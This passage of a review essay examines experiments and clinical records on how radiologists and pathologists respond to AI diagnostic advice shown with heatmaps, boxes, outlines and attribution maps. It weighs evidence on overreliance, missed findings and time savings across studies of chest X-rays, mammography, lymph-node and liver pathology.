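The boxes were also unusually convincing. Three radiologists drew them, including those for the wrong diagnoses, and made them tighter when the supposed AI was more confident. A real detector might mistake a skin fold or a shirt button for disease, which a physician could spot at a glance. A radiologist illustrating a wrong diagnosis will choose the place where it looks most believable. The low accuracy under wrong advice may therefore reflect how physicians respond to well-disguised errors more than how they would respond to the errors of actual products.

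### Fast agreement

The Johns Hopkins team also tried to find out why the boxes worked better when the advice was right. They measured "simple trust", which combines how closely a physician's final diagnosis agreed with the advice and how quickly the physician reached it. Suppose full agreement counts as 100 and full disagreement as −100, and the score is that number divided by the seconds spent on the advice. A physician who agrees after 10 seconds scores 10, one who agrees after 20 seconds scores 5, and one who rejects the advice after 10 seconds scores −10.

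Simple trust, which the researchers describe as "reliance without verification", was higher with boxes than with comparison images, whether the advice was right or wrong. Physicians with boxes spent about four seconds less on the advice (19 seconds against 23 when it was right, and 20 against 24 when it was wrong). The researchers warn that boxes could increase overreliance as well as reduce underreliance.

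If the boxes had made checking more efficient, physicians should have caught more of the wrong advice, and there is no sign that they did. This counts against efficient checking as the explanation for their faster decisions. Speed alone would not show carelessness, because a box shows the physician exactly where to look, and she can check that region in a few seconds. A comparison image requires her to read a note, study a second X-ray and work out which features the two have in common, which could take longer without verifying anything more.

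The type of explanation had no significant effect on the physicians' confidence in their diagnoses or on how useful they found the advice. They did not seem to notice the 7.5-point difference in accuracy between the two displays, so a hospital that chose between them by asking its doctors could easily miss it.

### When the map exposes the model's mistake

The classic argument for heatmaps is that they can expose a model's hidden flaw, such as a pneumothorax detector's reliance on chest drains. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested almost exactly this situation in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023).

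Researchers recruited hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. OR Manager's *Study* (2023) gives the number of participants as 457, while AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* gives it as 572. The participants diagnosed and chose treatments for patients with acute respiratory failure in nine written cases. When they had the AI's help, half saw only its decision, and the other half also saw an explanation that highlighted parts of the image. The participants were assigned to these groups at random, so the study avoids the problem of always showing the heatmap last.

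Some of the AI models were normal and others were deliberately biased. For example, one kind of biased model responded to low bone density in patients over 80, which doesn't show why a patient can't breathe. The explanations made the bias visible by highlighting the irrelevant features.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points when they used a normal model with explanations. With a biased model, their accuracy fell sharply, and the explanations did not help them recover. Because the heatmaps worked as intended, this is strong evidence against the classic argument that they help clinicians reject wrong advice, at least for clinicians who aren't radiologists.

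A heatmap can help with only the first of the three steps a clinician must take to reject wrong advice, which helps explain this result. She must notice that the colours lie over bone, then realise that the model relied on the bone and didn't merely produce a blurry map of the nearby lung. Finally, she must make the diagnosis herself, which may be why she wanted help in the first place. A short lesson on reading the maps might improve the second step, but it wouldn't help with the third.

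More explanation doesn't necessarily help clinicians reject wrong advice. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023) gave radiologists no information, some information or a lot of information to help them interpret an AI's suggestions about mammograms. They started from the premise that medical professionals are most likely to follow wrong suggestions when they have little means of questioning them. In a second experiment, they also tried to change the radiologists' attitude towards AI before the reading began. The 92 radiologists, who made 2,760 decisions across both experiments, tended to follow the suggestions, right or wrong, and the additional information did little to change this.

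### A study in which heatmaps halved overreliance

The best result for heatmaps comes from *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, by Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues. Six breast radiologists at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan read 200 mammograms three times between March and June 2024, first without AI, then with an AI's recommendation, and finally with the recommendation and a Grad-CAM heatmap.

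The recommendations resembled BI-RADS categories, the standard scale for grading how suspicious a mammogram looks. For 30% of the mammograms, the researchers secretly moved the recommendation by one category. A change of one category can matter a lot, because category 3 usually means that the woman should come back in six months, and category 4 that she should have a biopsy.

In half of these altered cases, the radiologists saw the recommendation before making a decision. They followed the wrong recommendation in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%) without heatmaps and 32 of 180 (17.8%) with them, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. In the other half, the radiologists decided first and then saw the recommendation. They switched from a correct decision to the wrong recommendation in 61 of 180 readings without heatmaps and 31 of 180 with them.

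Both rates fell by about half, much more than chance alone would normally produce. The raw counts imply that heatmaps multiplied the odds of following a wrong recommendation by 0.38, but the figure in the researchers' adjusted analysis is 0.56, a smaller effect. Starting from 36.1%, an odds ratio of 0.56 gives a rate of about 24%, so a third might be a better estimate of the reduction than a half.

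The more serious problem is that every radiologist saw the heatmaps in the last session. The sessions were at least a month apart, which should have helped them forget individual mammograms. But in the previous session, the AI had given wrong recommendations on 60 of 200 mammograms. A radiologist who caught even a third of those errors would have concluded that the AI was unreliable and followed it less often in the final session, with or without a heatmap.

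If distrust were the whole explanation, she should also have ignored more of the good advice. There is some evidence against this. On mammograms with unaltered recommendations, the radiologists' accuracy was 86.2% when they read alone and 90.1% with the AI and heatmaps, so they were apparently still benefiting from the AI. But they had already seen every mammogram twice, and familiarity could account for part of the gain. Their accuracy in the second session, when they had the AI but no heatmaps, would be a better comparison. If it was higher than 90.1%, the radiologists probably became more sceptical of all the AI's advice.

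Showing the heatmaps to half of the radiologists in the second session instead of the third would have resolved much of this.

### A falsified answer with a genuine map

The experiment may also have given the heatmaps an advantage they wouldn't have in practice. AuntMinnieEurope describes changes to the recommendations but none to the heatmaps, so the heatmaps probably came from the original model, which hadn't made the mistake the radiologists were supposed to catch.

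Suppose the model detects a suspicious mass and recommends category 4, but the researchers change the recommendation to category 3. The Grad-CAM map still highlights the mass because it is based on the model's original output. The radiologist notices that the map doesn't seem to fit the lower category, looks at the mass again and chooses category 4. The map helped her reject the wrong recommendation, but only because it still reflected the correct one.

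A model that is really mistaken doesn't give the clinician this help. If it has overlooked the mass, its heatmap won't highlight the mass either. If it has mistaken normal tissue for cancer, the heatmap will highlight that tissue and support the false alarm. For example, Chapagai and colleagues found plausible heatmaps for false alarms on chest X-rays.

How much this helped the radiologists depends on the display. If the software rescales each map's colours, recommendations of category 2 and category 4 could come with equally bright maps, and the contradiction would be hard to see. The maps may then have helped simply by getting the radiologists to look again at a particular place. That benefit could carry over to real errors if the place was worth looking at.

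Researchers could separate these possibilities by showing heatmaps for the model's own mistakes, or by training a second model to make particular mistakes and showing its heatmaps. Jabbour and colleagues came closer to this because their explanations matched their biased models, and those explanations did not help clinicians.

Altering the model's recommendation can also make it correct. If the model had recommended category 3 for a mammogram that deserved category 4, moving the recommendation up one category would have corrected it. A radiologist who followed the altered recommendation would be right, but would look biased unless the researchers had checked that case against a better standard.

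*Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026) shows that the measured benefit of AI help can depend on the labels and images used to test it. In the study, 51 Hungarian high-school students looked for osteoarthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without an AI that displayed its prediction, its confidence and a Grad-CAM map. The students' accuracy rose from 60.4% without the AI to 65.3% with it, a statistically significant gain, when their answers were scored against the labels in the public collection that supplied the X-rays. A radiologist and two residents then graded the same images and found 23 of them too ambiguous to call. On the remaining 27, accuracy rose from 78.4% to 80.8%, which could have been due to chance.

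The AI had learned from the same collection's labels. If a diseased knee is wrongly labeled healthy, the AI is likely to repeat the error, and a student who agrees with it is marked correct while one who notices the disease is marked wrong. The students' measured overreliance also depended on how the researchers treated the ambiguous knees. A study of high-school students can't show how radiologists use AI, but the same problem can occur in any study that uses unreliable labels to decide which advice is wrong.

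In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane warns trainees that a saliency map shows which part of an image influenced the AI but not why, and that it can make a wrong assessment more convincing. He recommends treating the map as a prompt to look again. This advice is compatible with his own experiment, in which a radiologist who looked again at the highlighted mass would have done well. He and his colleagues present the experiment as a demonstration under controlled conditions, not an estimate of how often such bias occurs in screening. Half the mammograms showed cancer, and the AI was wrong far more often than a product on the market should be.

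Another mammography experiment shows that a heatmap on the screen does not guarantee that radiologists will reject wrong advice. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. According to the *Augmentation or erosion?* review, the first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but even the most experienced group rated fewer than half correctly when it was wrong.

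Figures published by the Radiological Society of North America show that the interface displayed its results as a heatmap, which could be switched off. Nobody worked with a version that had no heatmap, so the radiologists might have done worse without it, but the maps clearly didn't solve most of the problem. The first ten suggestions were correct, which may explain some of the difference from the Milan result. Dratsch and colleagues taught their radiologists to trust the AI before it started making mistakes, while the radiologists in Milan had a whole session to learn that it made many.

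### Diseases that nothing marks

A radiologist can examine the area that a false alarm marks, but when a model misses a cancer, most products leave the area unmarked, so there is no box or patch of colour to question.

Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham studied such misses in an experiment published in *Radiology* in July 2026. Ten readers interpreted 60 mammograms without AI and, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. The tool's output overlays outlined suspicious regions, each with a score out of 100, and omitted any that scored below 10.

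The tool missed the cancer in 14 cases. In those cases, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the tool to 39% with it, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The typical reader found ten of the 14 cancers alone but only five or six with the tool.

The results for false alarms were the opposite. On 14 healthy cases that the tool had wrongly marked, median specificity rose from 21% to 39%. On one normal mammogram, six of the ten readers marked a suspicious region when they worked alone, but only two did with the tool, which had outlined three regions with scores of 10% to 35%. The low scores may have reassured them, since a low score gives readers a reason to dismiss a region that an outline alone does not.

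The readers missed more cancers and raised fewer false alarms in the second round. This could mean that they can handle false marks but not missing ones, or they may simply have become less willing to call anything suspicious. All ten readers worked without the tool first, so its effect is hard to separate from a general change between the two rounds. Their sensitivity on the 26 cancers that the tool marked correctly would help distinguish the two explanations. A general change should have lowered it, whereas reliance on the tool should have raised it or left it about the same.

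Eye tracking gives some evidence that the readers relied on the tool. On the missed cancers, their eyes paused 0.44 times per second with the tool, compared with 0.47 without it. AuntMinnie reports that each pause was also shorter, at 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. But the conference abstract on the research, *Automation bias in action* (2026), links the shorter pauses to false alarms, where the readers had improved. These changes are only 4% to 6%, and they seem too small to explain the loss of almost half the cancers. The readers may have looked at many of the cancers and dismissed them because the tool had not marked them.

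One X-ray in the Johns Hopkins experiment showed a hiatus hernia, where part of the stomach has moved up into the chest. When ChestAId identified the hernia, 149 of 170 physicians (88%) diagnosed it correctly, compared with 10 of 48 (21%) when ChestAId labelled the X-ray normal. Physicians shown boxes did about as badly with the wrong advice as those shown comparison images.

An attribution map can't help a radiologist find a cancer the model missed if the software shows maps only for positive findings. A developer could also display maps for negative findings, but a standard Grad-CAM map would show whatever faint evidence for cancer the model had found, scaled to the full colour range. The highlighted area might occasionally contain the missed cancer, but more often it would be harmless tissue, giving the radiologist an extra area to examine on every healthy woman's mammogram.

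The Nottingham team suggests that vendors prioritize reducing misses, because readers can dismiss false marks. The team also wants vendors to avoid adding marks, because median reading time rose from 25 seconds with no marks to 34 seconds with four or more. Lowering the threshold would reduce misses but add marks, so vendors need a better model to achieve both aims.

### What doctors look at when advice is unsafe

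Doctors could fail to benefit from an explanation because they ignore it or because they study it and draw the wrong conclusion. Eye tracking can help distinguish the two. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (2024), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues recorded where intensive care physicians looked when an AI gave them safe or unsafe treatment recommendations with explanations. The physicians looked more at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, but not noticeably more at the explanations that came with them. They seem to have recognised from the recommendation itself that something was wrong.

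This is less likely to happen in radiology. An experienced intensive care physician knows roughly what dose a patient should receive, so an extreme recommendation stands out. But a radiologist who reads "Pneumothorax suspected" has to go back to the X-ray to find out whether it is true, so she has more reason to consult a heatmap than the physician has to consult an explanation. Eye tracking with medical images could test whether she would do so when the advice is wrong.

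### Records from 117,000 scans

Experiments with falsified advice can't show how radiologists treat a product they use every day. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) used records of 117,063 CT scans to follow 389 radiologists in a large US hospital system that introduced an AI for detecting pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs.

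When the AI detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the radiologist's list and displays an orange alert with a preview of the most relevant slice and a heatmap over the suspicious region. When the AI finds nothing, the scan keeps its place in the list and gets a grey indicator, so the radiologist has no heatmap to check.

The radiologists agreed with 84% of the AI's positive results and 97% of its negative ones. The higher agreement with negative results doesn't show that they trusted the grey indicator too much, because most negative results are likely to be correct. Suppose 10% of scans show a clot and the AI has a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 86%, the averages that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite from a review of similar models. Out of 1,000 scans, the AI would mark 786 as negative, and 774 of those would be free of clots. A radiologist who never made a mistake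 would therefore agree with 98.5% of the negative results.

Under the same assumptions, the AI would flag 214 scans, but only 88 of them (41%) would show a clot, so radiologists who agreed with 84% of the flags would be accepting many false alarms. It is more likely that this product raises far fewer false alarms than the average model in the review. The records can't confirm this, because they show only whether the radiologist and the AI agreed, not which was right.

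The radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive results in the first year and 12% in the second. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues say the radiologists may have learned that the alerts were usually correct, or may have become less inclined to question them. The vendor also improved the interface during the study, so the display was not the same throughout. Every alert included a heatmap, so there were no alerts without one for comparison.

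The researchers measured how often radiologists examined the alerts by tracking how often they moved the cursor over one. Radiologists who did this for about a quarter of the alerts agreed with 91% of the positive results. Agreement was 81% both among those who rarely did it and among those who did it for almost half. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the radiologists who rarely examined alerts largely bypassed the AI, while those who examined almost half checked it carefully. If so, two radiologists could have the same rejection rate even though one used the heatmap and the other might not have used it at all.

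Follow-up scans provide only limited evidence of who was right. Among patients whose radiologist had diagnosed a clot that the AI had not detected, and who had another scan within 30 days, radiologist and AI agreed in 54% of cases that the follow-up scan showed no clot. The radiologist may have been wrong the first time, or the clot may have disappeared between scans, since doctors treat these patients with blood thinners.

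## Probability overlays and attribution maps in pathology

Some of the most encouraging results for AI displays come from pathology. Pathologists diagnose disease from thin slices of tissue, which many laboratories now scan and view on a screen. Software can mark areas of a scanned slide that look like tumour. The pathologist can then zoom in to the individual cells and judge the tissue directly, without knowing how the model works.

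### From a slide to an outline

A scanned slide is too large for a network to process whole, so software scores it patch by patch. Shrinking the image, as software often does with X-rays, would make the cells disappear. If tissue 25 mm wide were shrunk to 224 pixels across, each pixel would cover about a tenth of a millimetre.

Suppose the slide shows a sentinel lymph node, one of the first nodes to receive fluid draining from a breast tumour. If the cancer has spread to the lymph nodes, it has probably reached this one. Pathologists call a deposit larger than 2 mm a macrometastasis, one between 0.2 and 2 mm a micrometastasis, and anything smaller isolated tumour cells. Unlike isolated tumour cells, micrometastases and macrometastases usually lead to further treatment.

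On a screen 2,500 pixels wide that shows the whole 25 mm of tissue, the smallest micrometastasis would be 20 pixels across. The pathologist can't recognise cancer cells at that magnification, so she has to zoom in and search the slide one area at a time. About two-thirds of sentinel nodes contain no cancer, and she has to search those just as carefully.

Steiner, MacDonald and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of Deep Learning Assistance on the Histopathologic Review of Lymph Nodes*, tested LYmph Node Assistant (LYNA), a program that helps pathologists search lymph node slides for metastases. LYNA divides the slide into squares of 32 by 32 micrometres. A piece of tissue 25 mm on each side would give about 610,000 squares, of which the smallest micrometastasis would cover about 40. LYNA gives each square a tumour probability and converts the resulting heatmap into outlined regions, cyan for high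 confidence and green for moderate.

LYNA outlines every high-confidence region. If there are fewer than three, it also outlines the next highest-scoring regions, up to a total of three. For example, if a micrometastasis scores 0.97 and three clumps of normal immune cells score 0.60, 0.55 and 0.50, the pathologist might see the metastasis outlined in cyan, the first two clumps in green, and the last clump unmarked. Steiner and colleagues chose this rule because false marks on a slide tended to show the same kind of normal tissue, and real metastases usually scored higher.

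The outlines lie 32 micrometres outside the predicted edge of the tumour, so they don't cover the border that the pathologist needs to see. She zooms in on each outline and decides whether the cells are cancerous. If she is still unsure, she can order an immunostain, which uses antibodies to turn the tumour cells brown and gives her evidence that doesn't depend on the AI.

### Faster searches and fewer missed metastases

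Six pathologists, none of them a breast specialist, read 70 slides twice, once with LYNA and once without, at least four weeks apart. Half started with LYNA and half without, so practice should not have favoured either condition. With LYNA, their sensitivity for micrometastases rose from 83% to 91% (from 95 to 104 of 114 readings). Their average time on a slide with a micrometastasis fell from 117 seconds to 61.

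The six pathologists also rejected LYNA's false marks. It had outlined normal tissue on eight of the 24 cancer-free slides, and every pathologist correctly called all eight negative. By contrast, physicians in the Johns Hopkins chest X-ray experiment usually gave a wrong diagnosis when the advice was wrong. But radiologists had drawn the false boxes in that experiment, whereas LYNA's false marks were real model errors. One high-confidence outline surrounded dead fat, which every pathologist recognised.

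The pathologists also rejected some correct marks. On one slide, LYNA outlined a macrometastasis whose cells looked much like the normal tissue around them. All six pathologists called the slide negative with LYNA's help, compared with four without it. All six also missed one micrometastasis both with and without LYNA, although LYNA had marked some of its scattered cells. That slide accounts for six of the ten micrometastasis readings they got wrong with LYNA.

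LYNA's developers ran this study on a fairly small set of slides. More recent evidence comes from CONFIDENT-B, a trial in daily practice at a hospital in Utrecht. *Clinical implementation of artificial-intelligence-assisted detection of breast cancer metastases* (Van Dooijeweert, Flach and colleagues, 2024) reports on 190 sets of sentinel nodes that five breast pathologists examined between September 2022 and May 2023. The pathologists alternated between two weeks with a commercial program and two weeks without it. The program outlines suspicious cells in red, orange or yellow, from most to least likely to be cancer.

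Whenever the pathologist found no cancer, the laboratory made an immunostain, as it had before the trial. The stains protected patients and showed which metastases the pathologists had missed.

| Size of the metastasis | Found without the AI | Found with the AI | Marked by the program alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Isolated tumour cells | 0 of 7 | 3 of 11 | 8 of 18 |
| Micrometastasis | 7 of 14 | 8 of 10 | 23 of 24 |
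| Macrometastasis | 12 of 13 | 4 of 4 | 17 of 17 |

Before any immunostain, the pathologists found in total 19 of 34 metastases (56%) without the AI and 15 of 25 (60%) with it. These totals understate the difference, because the AI group happened to have more isolated tumour cells, which are the hardest to find. Applying the rates in the table to the trial's overall mix of sizes gives detection rates of 47% without the AI and 70% with it. The trial's main result was that, after adjustment for size, pathologists with the AI were 32% less likely to need an immunostain to find a metastasis.

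For micrometastases alone, the rise from 50% to 80% is based on 24 cases and could be due to chance. The pathologists also knew that an immunostain would catch anything they overlooked, which may explain why they found so few micrometastases unaided compared with the pathologists in the LYNA study. They might search more carefully in a laboratory that didn't use the stain.

The trial can't show whether the program's marks led to false diagnoses of cancer, because the laboratory did no immunostaining when the pathologist reported a metastasis. Van Dooijeweert and colleagues consider such errors highly unlikely. The LYNA study's results support this view, although a pathologist in a busy clinic might be less careful than one in an experiment.

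The AI also appeared to save time in Utrecht. A researcher with a stopwatch timed 27 readings, 23 of them by the same pathologist. The readings averaged 3 minutes 41 seconds with the AI and 6 minutes 4 seconds without it. *Deep neural network trained on gigapixel images improves lymph node metastasis detection* reports a similar saving in a study of six pathologists and 80 slides, where the median time per slide fell from 161 seconds to 111. False alarms in that study affected how long the pathologists spent on negative slides, so a program that marks too much normal tissue may save less time.

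Researchers are now testing similar tools on other cancers and tasks. Gorczynski, Tarján and Neittaanmäki (2026), in *Deep learning-assisted detection of lymph node metastases in bladder cancer*, trained a model on marked slides and studied its effect on pathologists' efficiency. *A Breast Vision Pathology Foundation Model for Real-world Clinical Utility* (2026) describes a larger crossover study in which eight pathologists made 3,824 interpretations of biopsies, frozen sections cut during operations, and tissue removed after drug treatment. The study reports better performance with the AI, but the AI always showed them a probability for the slide together with a heatmap, so some of the improvement may have come from the probability alone.

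### Tissue without a mark

With LYNA, pathologists read slides without cancer in an average of 111 seconds, down from 137. They were probably searching the unmarked tissue faster, because a pathologist who still searched the whole slide would save little time. Whether this is safe depends on how often the program leaves a metastasis unmarked and how many of those the pathologist would still find.

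The LYNA study couldn't test whether pathologists rely too much on an AI program when it misses a metastasis, because LYNA marked at least one region on every slide with a metastasis. In Utrecht, the program left only one of 24 micrometastases unmarked. A surgical instrument had burned that area of tissue, and the tumour cells were visible only on the immunostain, so the pathologist's failure to find them doesn't show that she relied too much on the program. The program left ten of 18 cases of isolated tumour cells unmarked, but the pathologists working without AI found none of their seven cases.

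Combining the two studies gives a rough estimate of the risk. Suppose 100 slides contain a micrometastasis and the program marks 96 of them. If a mark raises the pathologist's sensitivity from 83% to 91%, she finds about eight more metastases on those 96 slides. Even if she stopped looking at unmarked tissue altogether, and so missed the three or so she would have found unaided on the other four slides, she would find about five more in total. But if the program marked only 60 of the 100, she would gain only about five on the marked slides. She would have found 33 of the other 40 unaided, so missing five of those would cancel the benefit.

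In the Nottingham mammography experiment, readers found far fewer of the cancers the tool had missed when they used it than when they read alone. If pathologists react the same way, the program's sensitivity matters a great deal. The program marked 23 of 24 micrometastases in Utrecht, but with so few cases, its true sensitivity could plausibly be as low as 79%.

This uncertainty also affects a proposal by van Dooijeweert and colleagues. They suggest that, when a pathologist using AI finds nothing, the laboratory should make immunostains only for patients who had drug treatment before surgery, for whom isolated tumour cells matter. They estimate that this would save €7,500 to €12,500 per 100 sets of nodes, but acknowledge that a relevant micrometastasis may occasionally go unnoticed. Because immunostains also show the laboratory what the program has missed, a laboratory that adopted the proposal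 could keep staining a random sample of the other negative cases to measure how often this happens.

A program trained to find breast cancer in lymph nodes may leave a lymphoma or an infection unmarked because it wasn't trained to detect either one. The LYNA study included no such cases, so it can't show whether the outlines distract pathologists from these diseases.

A faint mark can also go unnoticed. In Utrecht, one pathologist overlooked a micrometastasis that the program had outlined in yellow and orange. The program drew about ten outlines per slide, seven of them yellow, and very few yellow ones contained cancer. The timed cases in the AI group averaged 11.7 slides. If those slides had the usual number of outlines, the pathologist had less than two seconds for each outline. The pathologists reported that they checked every outline unless they had already found an obvious metastasis,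 but at that speed they can't have done much more than glance at each one. Van Dooijeweert and colleagues want the software to show the outlined regions in three galleries, one per colour, so that pathologists can review them faster.

### Class activation maps for liver cancer

Pathologists benefited much less from an AI that helped them distinguish hepatocellular carcinoma from cholangiocarcinoma, two types of liver cancer. The distinction can decide whether a patient is eligible for a liver transplant. In *Impact of a deep learning assistant on the histopathologic classification*, Kiani, Uyumazturk and colleagues (2020) asked 11 pathologists at Stanford to classify 80 slides.

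Each pathologist read every slide both with and without the AI. For the assisted readings, the pathologist found an area of tumour and uploaded an image of it. The AI returned a probability for each cancer and a class activation map highlighting the parts of the image most consistent with the diagnosis. Accuracy was 89.8% without the AI and 91.4% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

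The researchers did find a significant improvement (p = 0.045) when they excluded two pathologists who didn't fit their categories of experience. But those two were less accurate with the AI (93.1%) than without it (96.9%), so excluding them was bound to increase the measured improvement.

The small average change hides two large effects. Dividing the assisted readings by whether the model was right gives these results:

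| Tumours | Accuracy without the AI | With the AI, when it was right | With the AI, when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grades 1 and 2 | 91.7% | 98.2% | 65.4% |
| Grade 3 | 76% | 94.7% | 31.0% |
| All | 89.8% | 97.8% | 56.8% |

The last two figures in the bottom row combine the study's published percentages and counts. Grade 3 tumours are the hardest to classify because their cells have lost most of the features of the tissue they came from. When the AI misclassified one of these tumours, the pathologists did worse than chance, so they must often have followed its answer.

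The first column includes all the slides, and the ones the AI got wrong may also have been harder for people, so Kiani and colleagues compared the same pathologists on the same slides with and without the AI. When the AI was wrong, using it cut the odds of a correct diagnosis to about a quarter of what they were without it. A rough calculation from these odds suggests that the pathologists would have got about 80% of those slides right without the AI, compared with 57% with it. In total, they gained about 45 correct diagnoses by using the AI and lost about 30, out of 880.

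Nobody received the probabilities without the map, so the study can't show whether the class activation maps made the errors more or less persuasive. The maps might not have helped because they pointed to tumour cells, and the pathologists had already found the tumour. They could zoom in on the highlighted cells and still not know which of the two cancers they were looking at. In practice they would have ordered immunostains, which were not available in the experiment.

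### Estimates and time pressure

Pathologists may follow wrong advice even without an attribution map if the advice is hard to check. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024), 28 pathologists, residents and other pathology staff estimated the percentage of tumour cells in a piece of tissue. Laboratories need this figure because some genetic tests are unreliable when a sample contains too little tumour. Checking the figure precisely would mean counting all the cells, so pathologists usually estimate it by eye.

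The participants assessed 20 images alone, then again two weeks later with an AI's estimate. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second time limit. The AI reduced the participants' average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the time limit and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

The researchers also counted how often the AI changed an answer to a practical question, whether the sample contained at least 25% tumour cells. Out of 560 assisted estimates, 29 changed from wrong to right in line with the AI's advice and 38 changed from right to wrong. The AI made the estimates more accurate on average but slightly increased the number of wrong decisions at the 25% threshold.

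Rosbach and colleagues report the 38 harmful changes as an automation bias rate of 7%. This rate could overstate the AI's influence, because people's estimates vary from one occasion to the next. Someone who first estimates 27% might estimate 23% two weeks later even without the AI's advice, but if the AI's estimate was also below 25%, the change would count as automation bias. A group that repeated the task without the AI would show how often such changes happen anyway.

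The rate is also a share of all 560 estimates, including those for which the AI was right and couldn't mislead anyone. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) uses a similar measure and reports that eight pathologists adopted a harmful AI error in 0.2% of assisted readings. Because this figure also counts readings in which the AI was right, it doesn't show how often the pathologists resisted wrong advice. If the AI were wrong in 2% of readings, for example, its errors would have misled them one time in ten.

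There were 19 harmful changes with the time limit and 19 without it, but those made under the limit led to estimates that were further from the truth, with an average error of 27.8 points instead of 19.4. This difference is uncertain because there were so few cases. A ten-second countdown is also a poor imitation of the pressure of a working day, which comes from the number of cases still waiting.

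Across all the images, participants relied on the AI more when they had less time. The researchers measured this by comparing the first estimate $I$, the AI's estimate $A$ and the final estimate $F$:

$$R=\frac{|F-I|}{|F-A|+|F-I|}.$$

A person who first estimates 20%, sees an AI estimate of 40% and settles on 30% scores 0.5. The average score rose from 0.49 without the time limit to 0.55 with it. However, the formula ignores the direction of the change, so someone who moved from 20% to 15% after seeing the same AI estimate would score 0.17 despite moving away from it.

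A later analysis of the same experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), avoids this problem. It modelled each final estimate as a weighted average of the person's first estimate and the AI's. The two had nearly equal influence, and the AI's weight increased under time pressure. Equal weighting can be sensible, since averaging two independent estimates often reduces error, but it becomes a problem when people give the AI the same weight on images where it is badly wrong.

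### What pathologists thought of maps for prostate cancer

In *Do explainable AI (XAI) methods improve the acceptance of AI* (2025), Manz, Bäcker and colleagues showed 15 pathologists in Augsburg an output overlay and attribution maps. The AI graded prostate cancer on the Gleason scale, which describes how abnormal the tumour's growth pattern is. For the overlay, it divided each slide into squares about a quarter of a millimetre wide and coloured them green for normal tissue and yellow, orange or red for Gleason patterns 3, 4 and 5. The attribution maps showed which parts of the squares had influenced these grades.

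Pathologists compared five attribution methods in 44 evaluations on ten slides. They preferred Grad-CAM++, a version of Grad-CAM designed to work better on images with several examples of the same thing. It received 3.95 out of 5 for highlighting the right regions, compared with 3.30 for plain gradient maps. The pathologists found the speckled maps harder to understand than the broad patches. In 29 of the 44 evaluations they agreed that the explanations were helpful, and in 27 that the explanations made the AI more trustworthy.

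These ratings are weak evidence of whether the maps would help pathologists catch mistakes, because the researchers had chosen slides that the AI graded accurately. During the study, the researchers also discovered that one of the two Grad-CAM displays was inverted and highlighted the areas that had influenced the AI least. Grad-CAM still came second out of five. The pathologists may have relied on the other Grad-CAM display, which showed each grade separately and was preferred in 33 of 44 evaluations. Even so, the inverted map evidently didn't stop them from rating Grad-CAM highly, and pathologists can't use a map to check the AI if they can't tell that the map is inverted.

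The pathologists also had trouble telling the AI's grades from the explanations of those grades. Red marked the most aggressive cancer on one display and the areas that most influenced the AI on another. Someone who confused the two could mistake a red patch of normal tissue for high-grade cancer. The risk remained even though the researchers had explained the displays beforehand and stayed in the room to answer questions.

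Grading is harder to check than detection. *Implementation of Artificial Intelligence in Diagnostic Practice as a Next Step*, an account of digital pathology in Utrecht, points out that immunostains can confirm whether a lymph node contains tumour, but laboratories have no comparable reference standard for grades or cell percentages. If a pathologist assigns pattern 3 to glands that the AI labels pattern 4, zooming in does not settle which is right. Pathologists often disagree about Gleason grades for the same reason.

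### The map, the search or the check

The overlays in the lymph-node studies did better than the class activation maps in the liver study, but the tools were used for different tasks, so this doesn't show that output overlays are the better kind of display. The lymph-node tools helped pathologists find something small that they could then recognise, while the liver tool suggested a classification for a tumour that the pathologist had already found but couldn't easily classify.

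The LYNA study provides good evidence that outlines help pathologists search for tumours. The outlines cut the reading time for micrometastases by almost half but barely changed it for macrometastases (39 seconds without LYNA and 34 with it), which are large enough to find without help. They didn't significantly improve accuracy on macrometastases either. If outlines worked mainly by making the AI's advice clearer or more convincing, they should have helped with these large tumours too, although the pathologists' accuracy on them was already so high that it had little room to improve.

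The pathologists probably rejected LYNA's false marks because those marks were easy to check. The two metastases that all six missed despite correct marks support this explanation. The cells in one looked almost normal and those in the other were widely scattered, so the pathologists couldn't confirm the marks by looking. The study of cell percentages is also consistent with this explanation, since the advice was hard to check and people made errors by following some of it.

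There is less evidence about whether the kind of map matters. In a pilot study, Steiner and colleagues showed LYNA's probabilities as a heatmap in a separate window next to the slide, and this display did not save as much time as the outlines. Neither display was an attribution map, and both came from the same predictions, so layout can matter even when the content is the same.

A direct test of whether the type of map matters would use lymph-node slides, with immunostains as the reference. Researchers would show all pathologists the same AI answer for each slide and randomly assign them to see it alone, with outlines based on patch probabilities, or with an attribution map. If both maps saved the same amount of time and prevented the same number of errors, the type of map would matter less than being shown where to look. To measure the effect of searching, the researchers could give some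 pathologists the whole slide and others only a small area around the suspicious cells. To measure the effect of checking, they could let only half of the pathologists see the immunostain before answering.

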